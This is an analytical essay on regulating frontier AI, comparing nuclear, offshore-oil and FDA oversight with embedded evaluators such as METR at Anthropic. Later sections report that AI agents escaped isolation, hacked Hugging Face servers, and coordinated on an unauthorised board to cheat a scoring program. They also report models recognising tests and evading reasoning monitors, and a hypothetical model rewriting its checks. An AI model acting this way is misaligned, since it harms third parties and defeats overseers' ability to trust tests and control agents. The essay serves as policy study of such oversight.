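In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, the American power companies set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Dorf and Sabel base their account of INPO on Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the companies' main incentive, which was that another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

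INPO collects reports of safety problems from every plant, identifies the dangerous ones, works out what caused them, and sends the lessons to all operators. Teams then visit each plant to see whether it has acted on those lessons. Dorf and Sabel describe visits in which up to six of the inspectors were experts on loan from other power companies. The team prepared for a week in Atlanta, then spent two weeks of twelve-hour days at the plant, watching people work and repeatedly asking why things had gone wrong. Its report went to the company's chief executive and board, so that middle managers could not soften the criticism. Once a year, INPO ranked all the plants in front of the assembled chief executives.

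Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell by 80 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and the number of times safety systems had to switch on fell by 60 per cent between 1985 and 1990. Dorf and Sabel call INPO an unqualified success on these measures.

That verdict is too strong for the evidence. The figures compare the industry with its own past, and no similar group of American plants outside INPO existed for comparison. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also imposed many new requirements after the accident, and operators gained another decade's experience with the same machines. Emergency shutdowns are expensive, so the companies had a financial reason to prevent them. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, because its inspectors worked directly on the causes of these events, but nobody can tell how much from the totals alone.

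The nuclear industry also had advantages that AI developers lack. Most power companies sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by helping one another. They ran a few types of reactor, almost all of which dated from before 1974, so a lesson from one plant often applied to another. What an AI developer learns from one model may not apply even to its own next model.

A nuclear plant also needed a demanding federal licence, and the NRC kept the power to make binding rules while INPO did much of the detailed work. The best-known success of experimentalist regulation therefore relied on licensing and a government agency with legal powers as well as peer pressure. It is good evidence for adding peer review to licensing, but much weaker evidence for replacing licensing with peer review.

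### Norwegian oil platforms

Norway's offshore oil industry is a better test of a regulator that works closely with companies. The Petroleum Safety Authority, as it was then called, set general safety requirements and let each company decide how to meet them. It issued a provisional "acknowledgement of compliance" instead of an operating permit, which left the company responsible for anything that went wrong. Teams of officials followed each major operator, reviewed its safety data and asked for improvements.

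This worked well by the usual measures. The Alexander L. Kielland platform capsized in 1980, killing 123 people, and Norway had no comparable disaster in the next 35 years. Small leaks of oil and gas also became less frequent over the long run. But in May 2010, gas rose from a well in the Gullfaks field to the platform above, and Sabel and colleagues write that only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe. The failures behind it closely resembled those in another near miss, at the Snorre A platform in 2004, and six years of supervision had not fixed them.

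Sabel and colleagues blame how the authority organised its work. It dealt with operators one at a time and did little to help them learn from one another. It focused mostly on risks that companies could calculate before work began, and its habits and union ties made injuries to individual workers a central concern. A company can have very few injuries and still be close to an explosion. At a BP refinery in Texas, a low injury rate misled managers before a fire killed 15 people in 2005.

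The industry did learn from pooling the evidence. The industry association and the main companies examined 33 gas and oil leaks from 2008 to 2012. Faulty equipment caused about 20 per cent of them, and people working on the equipment caused about 60 per cent. In most of those cases, the mistake came earlier, when somebody prepared the job with an outdated drawing or instructions that ignored past experience. An operator looking only at its own few leaks might easily have blamed the worker who carried out the job. The association turned the findings into a guideline for the whole industry, but companies could still decide how much to report and whether to follow the advice.

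Regulators who hold separate private talks with each AI developer risk repeating the Norwegian mistake. Officials could know every company well and still fail to notice that three of them had the same near miss. To get the benefits of experimentalism, a regulator therefore needs a common format for reports, staff who compare them, and a legal right to pass on the lessons.

### Plans without comparison

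Some American laws on toxic chemicals required only part of the cycle, and their effect faded. Massachusetts passed a law in 1989 that made companies write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, and 13 other states adopted similar rules. The laws relied on managers finding cheap improvements once they had to look for them. Sabel and colleagues report the economist Lori Bennear's finding that the planning requirements cut toxic releases by 30 per cent, but only for six years. They think the effect faded because companies did not have to carry out their plans and report the results, so nothing kept the process going after the easy savings had run out.

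California's frontier AI law also relies on companies' own plans. Unlike the toxics rules, it requires large developers to follow their plans, but it does not require developers to justify differences in their methods to one another or make the weakest catch up. Officials could therefore see useful improvement in the first few years and mistake it for a lasting effect.

### Europe's rivers and lakes

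The European Union's Water Framework Directive (2000) comes closer to the full cycle. It sets the goal of "good" status for rivers, lakes and groundwater, and national authorities draw up a plan for each river basin and revise it every six years. Governments and the European Commission work together on guidance and measurement under a Common Implementation Strategy. Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) present the directive and this strategy as a good illustration of experimentalist regulation.

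The EU's Water Framework Directive is a better example of the experimentalist process than of its success. Most of Europe's rivers and lakes missed the original 2015 deadline for reaching good status. This does not prove that the method failed, since farming, dams and old pollution are hard to change, and fixed rules might have done worse. Governments also gained more comparable information about their waters, which is some of the learning that the theory predicts. But better information does not itself reduce pollution, and governments had a good deal of room under the directive to postpone expensive decisions. For AI, a goal such as "acceptable catastrophic risk" would need a deadline, with consequences for companies that miss it.

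### What regulators learn from sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a more limited kind of experiment. A company temporarily tries a new product under the supervision of a regulator, which may relax a rule, advise on compliance or adapt its enforcement. The idea spread from financial technology, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known sandbox in 2016. A start-up with a new way of sending money abroad might serve a few hundred customers for six months before seeking full permission.

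The European Commission included sandboxes in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. *Experimental Regulations for AI* (Ranchordas, 2021) explains that companies would agree on a testing plan with the authorities and try their systems in a controlled setting. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 went further by requiring every member state to set up at least one. These schemes have limited relevance to frontier models because national authorities run them mainly for particular applications of AI.

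It is easier to show that a sandbox helped a company than that it taught the regulator anything. A start-up that leaves with advice, customers and a licence has clearly gained, but counting such start-ups does not measure what the regulator learned. That learning is useful only if it changes how the regulator treats companies that never took part, for example by leading it to drop a pointless rule or add a missing one.

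According to Ranchordas, a proper experiment needs clear objectives, a representative sample, and an evaluation during the trial or at the end. Sandboxes that rely on volunteers will struggle to get a representative sample. The companies that apply may be unusually confident in their products or unusually short of legal advice, and officials can't learn much about the rest of the industry from either group. Ranchordas also treats sandboxes as separate from experimentalist governance. A typical sandbox pairs one company with one regulator, so it lacks the comparison that Sabel's theory mainly relies on.

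Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) propose "policy sandboxes" in *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*. These would be more useful for powerful AI systems than ordinary sandboxes, which often remove oversight, because they add it and let officials adjust the requirements as evidence arrives. A regulator might start by requiring monthly test attacks on a model's safeguards, move to weekly ones if many succeed, and relax the schedule if few do. Cohen and colleagues would also let regulators license digital products before sale, so they see policy experiments as compatible with pre-market approval.

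### Secrecy, slow rules and empty threats

Close cooperation can make a regulator less accountable to the public. INPO does not publish its plant reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the public had no right to copies INPO had voluntarily given to the NRC. Supporters of secrecy say that operators are more honest in private and that frightened neighbours might misread a critical report. Dorf and Sabel accept that privacy sometimes helps but think INPO went too far. They point to an American law that makes factories publish their toxic releases. Companies that compared badly with others lost stock market value, and many cut their emissions without being ordered to.

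The best approach for AI is probably to publish how companies compare without revealing the details of attacks. A working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon should stay secret, but the public could still learn that attackers needed 5 hours to find one at one company and 80 at another, and that the regulator had given the first company six months to improve. Publishing these results would also make it harder for officials to excuse a company they had come to like.

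American law makes the revision stage difficult. Even a fairly informal federal rule takes about four years on average, according to Cohen and colleagues, and companies can use the public comment period to prepare lawsuits against it. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in four years. Dorf and Sabel concluded in 1998, from the long fight over car airbags, that an experimental rule needs some protection from litigation until it has had a chance to work. Congress could let an agency change technical requirements quickly within limits set by law. This would give officials more discretion, so the limits would need to be clear and the agency would have to publish its reasons.

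The evidence that the full cycle improves results remains thin. De Burca and colleagues say they do not try to evaluate its successes and failures. In *We need political not technological innovation*, Battistoni is concerned that supporters rely so heavily on the Montreal Protocol, whose lessons have done little for climate policy in three decades. Sabel and Simon concede that organisations can adopt all the right procedures and produce only meetings and paperwork if nobody intends to change anything. These are good reasons to doubt that the cycle would work by itself. But a regulator facing a danger it can't yet specify will still have to revise its rules, and comparing companies' results is a better way to do that than waiting for an accident.

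The need for a credible threat is a harder problem. The environmental group Bellona (2013) accused Norway's offshore regulator of ignoring grave problems and reported that prosecutors and other industries wanted the regulator to use sanctions more systematically. Defenders of experimentalism can reply that the theory already includes a penalty default, but using one takes political will, which the theory does not supply. A regulator that depends on companies' cooperation may also be slow to punish them.

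Europe's AI Office could at least use its enforcement powers in this way. California's penalties work against the cycle in one respect, because punishing a large developer for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. A company could be penalized for promising safeguards that last 80 hours and achieving 60, but not for promising 5 and achieving 6.

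## Evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

Officials can hold a developer to a promise about its safeguards only if someone outside the company can check those safeguards. In October 2026, Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work in its offices and use its internal systems. Before then, outsiders with access to its internal records had already learned things that a test of a finished model would have missed. But the evaluators now in its offices belong to a private organisation, are there at Anthropic's invitation and have no power to stop anything the company does.

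### Amodei's proposal

In June, Dario Amodei asked for outside tests of powerful models and a government power to block them. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

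A test before release comes too late for either problem, because both can arise while a company is still building and testing its models. Amodei therefore wants every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. It would examine training pipelines and processes as well as finished models.

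Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever code it writes passes a set of checks, and the model learns to rewrite the checks. A tester who receives only the finished model may conclude that it programs well. An evaluator with the training records can see that the model earned thousands of rewards by cheating, and can ask whether the company removed the cause or only taught the model to cheat less when somebody seems to be watching.

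Amodei also sees embedded evaluators as the way to verify a slowdown. If Anthropic and a rival agreed to wait two months before training a new model, neither could see inside the other's data centres, but evaluators at both companies could report whether they had waited. He cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work among a bank's staff. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, and he asked governments to require the other companies to accept them too.

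### The terms of METR's access

Anthropic turned to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. A METR staff member had also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, according to a list of METR's work.

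Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) made the new access public on 15 October. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. METR would see this material and publish the results of its assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several other evaluators.

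Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, workspace, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. They can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

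METR's main reviews of the autumn rested mostly on narrower access than this.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk, published 20 October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Assessment of research speed, 12 August to 29 October | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
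| Team of six, announced 15 October | Tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto, but can require some redactions |

These two reviews are therefore good evidence of what outsiders can learn from a company's documents, data and staff. It is too early to judge what six people with standing access will add.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR published the larger of the two reviews, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment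 for the work.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to models. Those dates matter because a company can use a model for months to help build its successor before the public learns of it, if the public ever does. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

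Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

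That interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR analysed the data in other ways, such as by changing its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

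METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, a company now moving at twice its old speed would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said the biggest of these was probably hiring.

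In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger change, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it is compatible with the lower figure. If a project takes five days of programming and five days of waiting for a training run, and AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the project still takes nearly five and a half days. The project as a whole is then less than twice as fast.

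Testing a finished model can show how well it performs research tasks, but not how much faster the company is building the next one. A regulator needs to know that to decide how often to check on the company. If a company's models now improve twice as fast, a risk report every six months has to cover what used to be a year's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs of this.

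### The private and the public risk report

METR could also compare two versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Brinsa recounts that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

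Anthropic's public sentence was not false, because it was consistent with the company's best guess. But most readers would take it to mean that Anthropic was sure of being below two, and privately it was not. The difference matters because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when automated research has become a more serious danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Testing the models would not have shown the evaluators that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public.

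METR had found weak evidence behind a reassuring conclusion before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Testing the model was the better method here, and inside access was useful mainly for showing how weak Anthropic's own argument was.

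### What the public could not see

METR's November assessment is hard to check because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could also list the kinds of evidence missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive.

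Anthropic has a reasonable argument for hiding a method of building AI faster, especially if it fears a race. But it also has an interest in how worrying the published evidence looks, so it should not be the only judge of what to remove. Government officials or a second evaluator could read the full text in confidence and decide whether each redaction was necessary.

Anthropic also narrowed the inquiry midway. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic says safety needs time to catch up, yet the public has no independent account of how much computing power the company devotes to it. An official with a legal right to the records could have insisted on an answer.

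### Misalignment and weak monitoring

The smaller review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed for METR the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

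Anthropic's case has several parts, and a finished model can provide evidence for only some of them. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, which a tester can at least try to draw out. It also argues that its training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced a pervasive, unnoticed fault. An evaluator needs to know how the company trained the model to assess that claim. Finally, Anthropic relies on monitoring and security systems, most of which customers never see, to limit the harm if a model misbehaves inside the company.

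Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could therefore easily have put too much trust in this monitoring, a safeguard that becomes essential if training has gone wrong.

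A safety case that rests on a model's limited ability also stops being valid as models improve. If METR's other estimate is right and Anthropic is now working about twice as fast as before, the company has roughly half as long to build safeguards that work on more capable models.

Evaluators found similar weaknesses at OpenAI. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says that it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Evaluators would have to return, or stay at the company, to find out whether the fixes work.

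Anthropic discovered one of its own failures because it was preparing for an outside review by METR. In July it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

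The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic had to put its records in order for an outside party, not because METR found it. The case for a veto rests on the same effect of having to prepare for outside review. A test of the released model would probably have missed these incidents, because they depended on a badly configured test and on models running without the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have.

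### The White House Accord and other proposals

Other companies have now promised outside evaluation too. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to form internal safety teams, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

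Under the same timetable, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against existing accounting rules, but the first AI auditors may have to start without an equivalent or use whatever standard the company proposes.

Even good standards would leave the scientific problem of how to measure AI risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" assumes measurements that nobody yet knows how to make. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to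 game the test. If Cotra is right, an evaluator's verdict is largely expert judgement, and other experts need to see the evidence to challenge it. This makes heavy redaction more damaging for AI than it would be in a field with established tests. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has also stressed that access has to come with expertise and repeatable tests.

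OpenAI has promised evaluators access similar to METR's at Anthropic. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes examiners inside AI companies. The examiners' value would depend heavily on who employs them, whether a company can send them away, and what happens when they object.

The policy writer Anton Leicht describes one version of the idea in more detail. A few people from an independent organisation would be based permanently at each company, where they could follow internal messages, examine logs and ask to speak to executives. Leicht argues that oversight should cover the company rather than each product, because many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up training, made long before release. The evaluators would also investigate incidents. Leicht notes that outside investigators had only six days to investigate the attack on Hugging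 Face.

Leicht prefers private evaluators partly because the American government lacks the expertise and partly because government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. The government would still decide whether to intervene, after asking the evaluators for information. In the short run, intervention might mean a telephone call from the White House. This could work quickly, but it would do little to protect companies from arbitrary intervention or the public from an administration that never intervened.

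There are also too few evaluators. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research some way behind and others able to do only parts of it. Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will either compete for a handful of experts or hire people who know much less. Evaluators may also become less willing to confront the companies as they grow familiar with them, though Leicht expects this danger to shrink if the government makes access compulsory.

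### Why this is not co-development

METR's position at Anthropic is a form of early inspection. It is not co-development with a regulator, because METR is not a regulator and has no power to set requirements. METR does help a little with the company's safeguards, since it reports weaknesses in the monitoring and has recommended better staff surveys, but Anthropic decides whether to act on the advice.

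If the six evaluators discovered halfway through a training run that a new model was learning to hide its mistakes, they could warn Anthropic's managers and publish their conclusion, perhaps with some of the evidence removed. They could not order a pause, and Anthropic would not need their consent to finish the model, use it internally or sell it. A public warning might embarrass the company into waiting, particularly since its chief executive has called for caution. In Europe, the AI Office could respond to the warning by demanding access to the model and requiring changes.

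## Whether there is a finished AI system to test

A developer that lets outsiders follow a model through training gives up time and secrecy. It could keep both if testing the finished model gave a regulator enough information. The product would have to change little after testing, behave in the test in ways that predict its behaviour in use, and do little harm before release. Drugs nearly meet all three conditions. Frontier models fall short on each, but a regulator can handle constant updates far more easily than a model that recognises a test or does damage during development.

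### A product that keeps changing

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on that model's abilities and safeguards, on 3 September and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than eleven weeks later. Its competitors release models about as quickly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, 16 of which came out after the researchers finished writing the questions in late July. The researchers had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to a newer model. A licence for Gemini 3.5 Flash would then have been little use to customers, because a different model was answering their requests.

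A model can also change while outsiders are testing it. SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening when its separate biological filters were switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio received the updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

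That exchange improved the model, which is how supporters of supervision think oversight should work. It also left only a week to test whether the fix worked on requests SecureBio had not already tried.

SecureBio tested several versions with the same weights but different safeguards. Testing a version with no safeguards indicates what someone could do with stolen weights, and testing the production version indicates what a customer could do. An official who approves "GPT-6.2 Astra" therefore has to approve a particular combination of weights, filters and settings.

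Customers change the product further. A hospital might give Heron, the imaginary model that won its licence in October, access to patient records, while a bank might let it move money. Heron's developer tested neither arrangement. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators may want to approve what customers do as well, but customers usually have less expertise than the developer and less access to the model. The variety also makes evidence harder to pool. Reports from thousands of patients who took the same molecule add up to a good estimate of its risks, but reports from a hospital and a bank that gave Heron different tools may not give a good estimate of Heron's.

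A general-purpose model also has no single use to test it for. According to the AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a summary of a discussion among experts, FDA-style review works best for particular applications and may be unworkable for the underlying model, because nobody can list its possible harms in advance. This objection is weaker if the model must pass tests only for a few named dangers, such as the four in Amodei's proposal.

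### Two approaches to changing medical software

The FDA has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices. A company that sells software for reading scans may want to improve it every few months, but American device law was written in 1976 for products that change slowly.

In 2017 the agency began a pilot called Pre-Cert to explore judging the company more and each product less. Officials would assess a software maker's culture and working practices, review trusted makers' products more quickly, and monitor how those products performed after sale. Leicht's argument for overseeing AI companies rather than individual products follows much the same logic.

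The FDA ended the pilot in 2022. It concluded in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) that the approach was not practical under existing law. The agency could not make companies hand over information that the law did not already require. It took only nine participants, since collecting the same information from ten or more would have required approval from the White House budget office. It also had few products to test. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* recounts that at least one expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the legal authority.

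The problems with the appraisals are more relevant to AI than those obstacles, which are not evidence against the idea itself. Officials carried out the first appraisals without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. They also found that appraising the company could not replace separate checks of how well every moderate-risk device worked for patients and resisted hackers. A careful company can still make a dangerous product, so a regulator that inspects AI developers will also need to test their models.

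The FDA has had more success with the predetermined change control plan. A company describes the changes it plans to make in its original application, and the agency approves them along with the product. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), the company can make those changes without a new application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

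Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding on brain scans. The FDA has approved it for scanners from two manufacturers, and it finds 92 per cent of bleeds. The company wants to add a third manufacturer's scanners and retrain the software every three months, so its plan describes those two changes. In the protocol, the company promises to collect new scans from ten hospitals and test each version on 1,000 scans it did not use in training, 500 of them with bleeding. A new version must find at least 460 of the 500 bleeds and raise no more false alarms than the old one. The company also considers the risk that retraining might improve the software on the new scanners but make it worse on the old ones, so it agrees to check the results for each manufacturer separately.

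The company can release a new version at once if it finds 471 bleeds and passes the other checks, but hospitals keep the old version if the new one finds only 448. The company must apply again if it wants the software to look for tumours too, because the plan covers only bleeding. It also needs new scans for each round of tests, just as an AI regulator needs new questions after each repair.

A plan like this would suit many updates to a frontier model. An agency could let Heron's developer change a filter or correct unwanted behavior without waiting weeks for permission, as long as the model stayed below set scores for hacking and biological weapons and its safeguards still held for the required number of hours. Officials would also agree to the boundary beforehand, which is better than letting each large developer decide which modifications count as substantial, as California does.

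The plan would not work for the December update that lets Heron browse the web and run programs unattended for hours. The brain-scan company can write a precise protocol because its software has one job and every scan has a right answer. Nobody can write a protocol that precise for everything an unattended agent might try. Change control plans would remove most of the burden of small updates, but officials would still have to review a model again whenever it gained an important new ability.

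### Whether a test predicts behaviour in use

Even a model that never changes may behave differently after testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was under evaluation. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the system card in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

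A model that recognises a test may behave better because of it, which makes a good result much harder to interpret. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 10 per cent of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, 200 trials should produce about 20 failures. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, 200 trials should produce about one failure, with a 37 per cent chance of none. With 1,000 trials the tester would probably see about five failures, but might then estimate the real rate at 0.5 per cent, one-twentieth of the true figure.

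OpenAI's September launch of GPT-6 Astra raised this problem. The company had built a new test of whether a model would go beyond its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures did not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the model's remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The fall from 48 per cent to zero is probably good news, but a regulator could not treat it as proof that the fault had gone.

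Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by copying real customers' tasks. A regulator that supervises a model in use can also learn how it behaves outside tests, for example from a release to a few hundred customers. That evidence is of limited help with rare disasters, which may not happen in so small a release. Supervisors who rely on reading a model's reasoning will also learn less if models get better at evading such monitoring.

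Models can also be unreliable for more ordinary reasons. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related versions, and they asked each model every question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or sixteen right answers in a row. The five best averaged 86 per cent on that measure.

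Small differences between models became large when the models had to succeed repeatedly. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on succeeding sixteen times in a row, at 63 per cent against 92. Success on some versions of a question also did not guarantee success on the rest. When one of the twelve best models failed on any of a question's four versions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time.

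Scores also depended heavily on how much reasoning the customer pays for. On sixteen in a row, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35 per cent at low effort and 68 per cent at its highest setting. An official who tests only the highest setting might approve a model that many customers run at a cheaper, less reliable one.

These results exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People also made mistakes, answering 91 per cent of the original questions correctly. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images. The exam did not test whether models refuse dangerous requests.

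The method is still useful for testing safeguards, where an attacker needs only one failure. If a filter blocks 98 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, somebody who tries 50 wordings has about a 64 per cent chance of getting through. A regulator should therefore require testers to repeat each attack with varied wording and report how often the safeguard blocked every attempt. This takes more computing power, but a gatekeeper could easily manage it. Repetition helps much less with evaluation awareness, because it mostly measures more precisely how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

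### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, partly to decide which safeguards they would need, and had given them weaker safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been isolated from the internet reached it and took control of servers at Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and limited private data. They later gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. The research model did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

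The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. They worked out how to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the result. In this case, thinking about the test made the agents behave worse. OpenAI found that many kept going because they expected the program to reject a cheated answer, although it made no such check.

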